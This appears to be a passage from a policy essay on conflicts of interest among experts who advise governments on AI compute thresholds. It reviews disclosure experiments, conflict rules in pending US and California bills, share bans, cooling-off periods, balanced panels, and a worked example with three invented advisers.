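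The panel might ask the five to explain technical points before they leave, but in the United States that advice could itself violate section 208. Replacements would come from the same small pool of experts and might have the same conflicts. An agency can avoid some of this trouble by reviewing candidates' interests before it appoints the panel, when it can still choose a different mix of people. Here, that review would have revealed the five conflicts before work began.

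### Experiments on disclosure

Agencies that cannot do without certain experts often settle for disclosure. In theory, people who know about a conflict will treat the advice with suitable caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) and found that disclosure could leave people worse off.

Their experiment used jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The researchers assigned 147 students to be either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and had the adviser's written suggestion to help them guess its value.

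Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less as the error grew, and nothing if the error exceeded $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. In half of the conflicted groups, a note under the adviser's suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid. At the end, the researchers paid everyone for one randomly chosen round, plus $7.50.

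*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up paper, reports a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers, unlike estimators, knew the prices of similar houses nearby. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, so an adviser could gain or lose a reputation. Conflicted advisers in the disclosure group had to write out the disclosure by hand. Payments followed the same principle as before.

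| Average result | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coin jars: estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coin jars: estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | about $204,500 | about $236,000 | about $255,000 |
| Houses: estimator's guess | about $203,000 | about $221,000 | about $230,000 |
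| Houses: estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

In both experiments, disclosure made the advice more biased. Estimators became more sceptical, but not enough to offset the added bias. In the house experiment, disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000, while the amount estimators took off rose by only about $14,000. The estimators' earnings fell by more than a third.

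The coin experiment is weaker evidence. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right. Estimators still earned less because their individual guesses varied more widely, but the drop in earnings was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Most people had underestimated the jars, which was part of the reason for the house experiment. In that experiment, the drop in earnings was significant, although the rise in the average guess was not.

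Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, give two reasons why disclosure can make advisers more biased. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. Others feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, and participants in a follow-up study judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. A smaller group of advisers instead toned down their advice in case it looked suspicious.

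An adviser could easily exaggerate when recommending an AI threshold. Suppose she privately thinks 3 × 10^25 operations is right, but she owns shares that would gain from a higher number. If she doesn't disclose the shares, she recommends 6 × 10^25 and officials accept it. If she does disclose them, she expects officials to be wary and recommends 1.2 × 10^26. Should they then cut her figure by a third, the threshold becomes 8 × 10^25, which is further from her honest view than the one they would have set without disclosure.

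Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two die rolls for prizes, one with more than twice the expected value of the other. Conflicted advisers gained only if the other person chose the worse roll. When they recommended that roll, 52% of people followed the advice if the adviser didn't disclose the conflict and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it, even though disclosure made people trust the advice less. Many felt pressure to help the adviser or did not want to imply that the adviser was corrupt.

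That pressure was much weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict privately. People were also less likely to follow the bad advice if they could decide in private or had time to think. Officials may therefore find it easier to disagree with an adviser if they read about the adviser's shares on a form before the meeting than if the adviser tells them during it.

A suggested number can influence people even when they have reason to distrust it. Cain describes an unpublished study in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that whoever suggested the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. The first person to propose a threshold of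 10^26 in a meeting may have a similar advantage.

### How far the experiments apply

Unlike students playing for a few dollars, scientists who advise a government have professional reputations, and rivals can publish replies to their recommendations. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that experiments on disclosure disagree, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. But they are sceptical of the more favourable experiments because many made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They still concluded that compulsory disclosure could make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

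Cain warned against concluding that disclosure generally backfires. He expected it to help experienced people who know how much to discount the advice they receive, such as managers in government agencies. Officials who set an AI threshold may have long experience of lobbying, but few have seen enough advice on thresholds to know how much to discount it. Nobody later tells them the correct threshold, whereas the researchers did announce the value of the jars.

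The students learned from the note under each suggestion that the adviser wanted a high guess, but officials cannot tell from a declaration of lab shares whether the adviser would gain from a higher or lower threshold.

In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people gave less weight to a conflicted adviser when they also got a second opinion from an adviser without a conflict. The second opinion seemed to help only if people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A government may struggle to meet these conditions when setting AI thresholds, because it first has to find a knowledgeable adviser with no conflict.

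### The case for disclosure

The experiments mostly tested whether the person receiving advice could correct for a conflict. Publication also lets journalists, MPs and rival experts check the adviser's interests and the government's response. For example, the officials who had privately reviewed Clifford's conflict thought recusal was enough. MPs disagreed once they knew about the job, and he resigned within days, without anyone having to estimate how biased he might be. One case cannot prove that publicity usually works, and publicity can also drive out a good adviser whose conflict was manageable.

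People may also avoid a conflict if they know they will have to disclose it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on health and safety warnings which found that any benefits came more often from the companies that had to disclose than from the people who read the warnings. An adviser who expects her holdings to appear in a public register might sell her lab shares before she applies, much as Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan after public criticism.

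Some people will keep a conflict of interest and find a way not to disclose it. Cain argued that a disclosure rule can lead advisers to arrange their affairs so that it does not apply to them, even at some sacrifice. An expert with valuable shares in a lab could turn down a place on a formal panel and advise the same officials informally, which requires no disclosure in the United States.

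## Rules proposed for threshold advisers

Legislators and ethics bodies have designed most of their stricter conflict-of-interest proposals for government in general. The bills that would set an AI threshold contain few rules about who may advise on it, although some would make that advice far more consequential than it is today.

### Clauses in the federal AI bills

In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license advanced models, with strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to limit regulatory capture and the revolving door. The bill they introduced two years later, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has no clause on conflicts of interest, disclosure or cooling-off periods. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a compulsory testing programme for models trained with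 more than 10^26 operations. The programme would include independent outside assessments where feasible, but the bill does not define independence.

The bill does limit advisers' power in another way, because a new threshold proposed by the Secretary of Energy would take effect only after a joint resolution approving it became law. An adviser with shares in an AI lab would have to persuade Congress as well as the Secretary. However, a slow or divided Congress could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

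Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause work on models trained with 10^25 operations or more. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, describes an advisory board of AI experts that would give a new Department of Artificial Intelligence "independent scientific and technical advice". The summary does not explain what would make a member independent. If the department appointed the members as special government employees, section 208 would normally apply to them anyway.

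According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill's pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If strict limits on shareholdings and past jobs delayed hiring by six months, the pause could also last six months longer. This would give labs a reason to argue for lenient conflict rules and people who wanted a long pause a reason to argue for strict ones, whatever either side thought about ethics.

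The department would also need advice on matters other than computation. The bill lists six "precursor" traits and would bar anyone from building, owning, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, current models already meet this description. An expert who advised on whether a particular model had the trait could help decide whether its developer stayed in business, since the penalties include dissolving the company and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

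The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered its chances poor in a Republican-controlled Congress. Like every other pending federal bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar told an interviewer in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed at AI that builds better AI, and that he thought some Republicans might support it.

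Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have taken a more moderate approach in their Great American AI Act, which they released as a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). For three years, it would override state laws aimed specifically at AI development. This would probably suspend the California and New York thresholds and move most American work on thresholds to Washington. The draft has more on advisers than the other two bills, including a rule on fellows and money for government experts.

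### Disclosing grants and fellowships

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a rule for contractors, consultants and fellows from outside government. Before one of them did any AI work for an agency, that person and the head of the agency would both have to certify that the work did not include "inherently governmental functions". The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, another bill in the U.S. Congress, also has a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

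Under the usual federal definition, these functions include making binding decisions for the government but normally exclude giving advice. A fellow paid by a safety philanthropy could therefore sign the certificate and still recommend a threshold of 10^25, as long as someone else approved it. According to the summary, the certificate does not have to identify who pays the fellow. It would not cover fellows in congressional offices, because they do not work for an agency.

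A wider disclosure rule would be more useful. Wei and colleagues recommended stricter transparency requirements, but none of the three federal proposals is known to require advisers to disclose grants. An effective rule would require advisers to disclose the source and size of any grant, fellowship or salary from the past few years. They would also have to disclose who funds their employer, because otherwise a donor who pays for a think tank would stay hidden.

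Such a rule would cover past and present funding from both companies and philanthropies. It would not cover advisers' hopes of a future job or grant, and experiments on disclosure suggest that officials might not discount biased advice enough. The rule should deter few candidates, though some might refuse a post if the list of their funders were public, particularly after Politico's reporting drew attention to individual fellows in 2023. Agencies could publish organisations and amounts but withhold family details.

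### Share bans and limits on waivers

A simple ban on advisers owning stock in AI companies would replace the current dollar limits. Under a similar Food and Drug Administration rule, employees who must file financial disclosure reports generally cannot own shares in companies that the agency significantly regulates, though special government employees are exempt. The Commerce Department could write such a rule for CAISI without waiting for Congress if the Office of Government Ethics agreed.

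The general conflict-of-interest bills in Congress target people more powerful than technical advisers. Hawley's HONEST Act, which a Senate committee approved in July 2025, would restrict share ownership by elected officials. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, first introduced in 2018 and never passed, would also stop senior agency officials from owning individual stocks. Neither would necessarily cover an engineer who spends 40 days a year advising on how to count computation.

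California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred people working on thresholds from having a financial interest in any company they regulated. The ban covered the nine members of a proposed Board of Frontier Models, both when they were appointed and during their term. Members also had to be free of outside influence and could not hold an incompatible job. Such a ban would have mattered more for them than for most advisers, because the board's decisions would have been binding. A state agency would have updated the threshold every year from 2027, but its regulations could take effect only with the board's approval.

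A share ban would cover the financial stakes that section 208 already covers and remove arguments about whether a decision affects a particular company. It would not cover former colleagues, future jobs or funding ties. It could also be expensive for advisers. Suppose an engineer sells $400,000 of lab shares, all of it taxable gain. At a combined federal rate of 18.8%, she would owe $75,200 in tax, which she could not defer as a special government employee. If Congress let such employees defer the tax, a share ban would deter far fewer candidates.

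An adviser can seek a waiver instead of selling a conflicting holding. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed the SEER Act in 2025, after the controversy over Elon Musk's work as a special government employee. It would apply more of the ordinary ethics rules to such employees after 60 days of service and make more information about their waivers public. It has not become law. The Act would have been relevant to David Sacks, who served far longer than 60 days, but it would have little effect on an expert who attends six panel meetings a year.

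In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to reduce the rate at which it granted conflict-of-interest waivers to advisory committee members by 25% over five years. Congress dropped the limit in 2012, after complaints that committees could not find enough qualified people. A similar limit would probably cause more difficulty in AI, where the pool of experts is smaller. The rules could instead require an agency to advertise the post, explain publicly why nobody without the conflict was suitable, and get an independent body's consent before granting a waiver. That would make waivers slower but still allow them for the rare expert whom nobody can replace.

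### Longer cooling-off periods and real sanctions

Proposals for longer cooling-off periods mostly apply to people leaving government. Warren's anti-corruption bill would stop the largest companies from hiring former senior officials for four years. In Britain, the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended in 2021 that officials with significant and direct responsibility for a policy be barred for two years from joining a company it affects. The British proposal is better suited to thresholds because it depends on what the official did, not only on rank. Applied in America, it would cover many of the technical staff who fall below the pay level for the one-year contact ban.

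These bans cover future employment, which disclosure and divestment do not. They miss officials who move to a philanthropy or a campaign group and start lobbying on the same threshold, unless the rules treat those employers like companies. They may also hurt recruitment more than the other proposals. If a scientist could earn $500,000 a year more at a lab than anywhere else, a four-year ban would cost her $2 million, and she would know this before accepting the government post. A ban on contacting the government about the threshold she worked on would cost her much less and would stop the conduct that most worries critics.

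Some people also want a waiting period before government service. Making recruits wait two years after leaving a lab would give old loyalties time to fade, but it would also leave their knowledge more out of date, especially as AI develops faster. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Somebody who left a lab two years ago may have missed the training methods that a threshold most needs to cover.

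Britain's immediate problem is enforcing its Business Appointment Rules. In June 2026 the Civil Service Commission asked for suggested changes to them (Civil Service World, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, 2026). A month later the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended stronger rules and said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The consultation did not itself change the rules, and the recommendations do not bind the government.

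Sanctions would make existing conditions more credible without keeping anybody out of government, so they should have little effect on recruitment. They would do nothing about conduct the conditions allow. James Lowe, for instance, joined Anthropic with no specific ban on lobbying, so even the heaviest fine would not have restrained him. Penalizing the new employer might work better than penalizing the individual, since a frontier lab could easily reimburse an employee's fine but might worry about losing government contracts.

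The Ethics and Integrity Commission also wanted a wider lobbying register, to make it easier to see who is trying to influence ministers and senior officials. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not a company's own employees. A wider register could cover outsiders who advise a minister by telephone without holding a post, a group that most of the other proposals miss.

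### Balanced panels

Balance rules allow experts to have ties but try to stop any one kind from dominating. SB 1047 would have done this by dividing the seats on its board. The governor would have appointed five members: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and a Senate committee would have chosen the other two members.

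The industry seat would have been awkward to fill. An employee of a frontier lab would have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the member would have had to come from a business below the threshold. A small developer might know a lot about AI but little about training runs of 10^26 operations. It might also have an interest in how the threshold affected its larger competitors.

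Under terms that the General Assembly adopted in August 2025, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The terms do not ban lab employees. This leniency is easier to defend because the panel's reports are meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so its members cannot set thresholds.

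The limit on affiliations stops any one lab from filling the panel, but 20 labs could in theory supply all 40 members. The limit also does not cover donors, so 20 institutes with the same main funder would count as 20 separate affiliations.

A person's job also doesn't reliably predict her opinions. According to Cappelletti, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. A government could give either of them an industry seat and end up with a panel that unanimously wanted a pause. To get a range of views, it would have to ask candidates what they think about the threshold and look at their funding as well as their employer. But a minister could abuse this process by choosing the opinions herself and then calling the panel balanced.

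Balance rules exclude few individuals, so they hinder recruitment less than bans do. They can still leave a seat empty for months if only a handful of people fit its description.

### Paying for government's own experts

Obernolte and Trahan's draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its 2026 budget. It would also let CAISI pay critical technical experts above the normal federal scale. If CAISI spent a third of the money on experts costing $400,000 each, including benefits and overheads, it could employ about 83 of them. The authorisation only sets a ceiling, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

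Public funding is the only proposal here that would increase the supply of advisers. It would reduce the government's need to borrow staff from think tanks or use special government employees who keep outside jobs. It would not remove recruits' existing ties, and higher salaries might attract more people from labs. But a centre with 83 experts could have one check another's work and reassign a case when a conflict arose, which is difficult with only three experts.

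The draft would also let CAISI collect fees from large frontier developers and from the independent organisations that audit them. Even if the fees were compulsory, CAISI's managers might worry about their budget if a company threatened to leave the country or stop training large models. Funding CAISI from ordinary tax revenue would avoid this problem but leave its budget more exposed to political cuts.

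Auditors could also have a conflict of interest if they advised on thresholds. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor, so auditors might earn more if a lower revenue threshold brought in more developers. CAISI could revoke an auditor's licence for a "material failure of independence", but this would protect the audits and not necessarily an auditor's advice on where to set the threshold.

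### Evidence without a vote

If a government adopted the share ban, the waiting period and the limits on waivers together, its advisers could have no conflicts of interest but also no recent experience of training a frontier model. They might set a threshold that labs could easily avoid, or one that covered hundreds of harmless models. They would also depend more on what companies chose to tell them, which could increase the industry influence that the rules were meant to limit.

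One reply is that a panel can learn from experts with conflicts of interest without letting them decide. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, calls experts who have both critical knowledge and a conflict of interest "invited specialists". They can share what they know at its meetings, but they do not draft the sections that interpret the cancer data or take part in the final evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration has non-voting industry representatives on many of its advisory committees.

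For an AI threshold, the voting members could first write down their questions, such as how much computation labs spend on reinforcement learning. Witnesses from several labs and safety groups would answer in writing, with their ties listed at the top, and then in person. After the witnesses leave, the voting members and their own staff would draft the recommendation, and the panel would publish as much of the evidence as security allows. In the United States, the witnesses would need to appear as outsiders, because a special government employee who only gives evidence is still giving advice, which section 208 counts as taking part.

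Research on drug committees offers some guidance on how much it matters whether advisers with conflicts of interest vote. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings of American drug advisory committees and found that excluding members with conflicts would often have made the vote less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied nearly 1,400 voters and found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to support it, but those with ties to its competitors as well showed no such bias.

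These results suggest that taking away a vote may not change many outcomes, but they do not measure how much conflicted members swayed the others. A lab scientist who explains why 5 × 10^25 is unworkable could influence all nine members of a panel, which would matter more than the scientist's own vote. Separating evidence from voting helps only if the voting members can challenge what they hear. To do that, they need technical staff, access to test results and time, all of which cost money.

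The separation still prevents the witness from quietly shaping the wording of the recommendation, and it lets outsiders compare her evidence with what the panel decided. It makes recruitment only slightly harder, though some prominent experts may not want to attend if they cannot vote.

### Three invented advisers

Suppose a panel must choose between thresholds of 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three experts apply to join it.

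- **The engineer** left a frontier lab 14 months ago and owns $400,000 of its listed shares.
- **The researcher** works at a nonprofit institute. One philanthropy, which campaigns for the lower threshold, pays her whole salary.
- **The professor** has never worked for a lab or owned shares in one, but a lab that wants the higher threshold supplies 40% of her research budget through her university.

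| Rule | Engineer | Researcher | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of shares only | Declares her shares | Nothing to declare | Nothing to declare |
| Disclosure of shares and funding | Declares her shares | Declares the philanthropy | Declares the lab |
| Ban on AI shares | Must sell | No effect | No effect |
| No waivers | Must sell or withdraw | Usually no effect | Usually no effect |
| Two-year wait after leaving a lab | Must wait ten more months | No effect | No effect |
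| Two-year ban on joining a lab afterwards | Cannot return to her old employer | Can return to her institute | Can return to her lab-funded research |
| Seats divided by background | Industry | AI safety | Academia |

The engineer is subject to every restriction, while the other two can satisfy nearly all of them by filling in a form. Part of this difference is justified, because a new threshold affects her finances directly but affects theirs only if a funder reacts to it. The engineer can also end her conflict by selling her holdings, whereas the researcher would have to give up her salary.

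Once the engineer has sold, however, the waiting period is hard to defend for this task. She has no stake in the result and may know more about large training runs than anyone else on the panel. The professor, by contrast, still receives funding while voting. A longer wait makes more sense if the panel will judge models from the engineer's old lab, because friendships and grudges matter more in those decisions.

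The rule on later jobs is unequal in a different way. It keeps the engineer from going back to a lab but lets the researcher vote for the lower threshold and then immediately resume campaigning for it with the same donor's money. If the worry is that people will use inside knowledge to lobby, all three should be temporarily banned from lobbying about this threshold. The professor could then resume her research, and the engineer could take a technical job.

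The seat categories hide the professor's tie to industry, because she counts as an independent academic even though a lab pays for a large part of her work. If the panel already had a member from industry, her appointment might unintentionally give companies a second sympathetic voice.

The researcher and the professor have similar ties, so one rule could cover both. It could, for example, bar an adviser from voting if a single funder with a declared position on the threshold supplied more than a quarter of her salary or research budget. The European Food Safety Authority already uses a 25% limit for private research funding. Under this rule the researcher, at 100%, and the professor, at 40%, could give evidence but not vote. The engineer could vote after selling her shares.

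The limit would need to apply to the combined funding from funders with the same interest. Otherwise, another professor could receive 15% of her budget from each of five labs and stay within the limit, even though labs supplied 75% of her budget in total. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that ties to competing companies can offset each other, but this is less likely if all five labs have models between the two proposed thresholds and would benefit from the higher one.

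Such a rule would probably exclude more safety researchers than academics from voting, because a few donors fund most independent safety work while universities have other sources of income. This is a real drawback, and opponents could fairly say that the rule favours industry in practice. An exemption for philanthropies would let the researcher vote but not the professor, although neither stands to gain directly from the threshold. Public grants for safety research would be better, since they would let such researchers vote without depending on a campaigning donor for their income.
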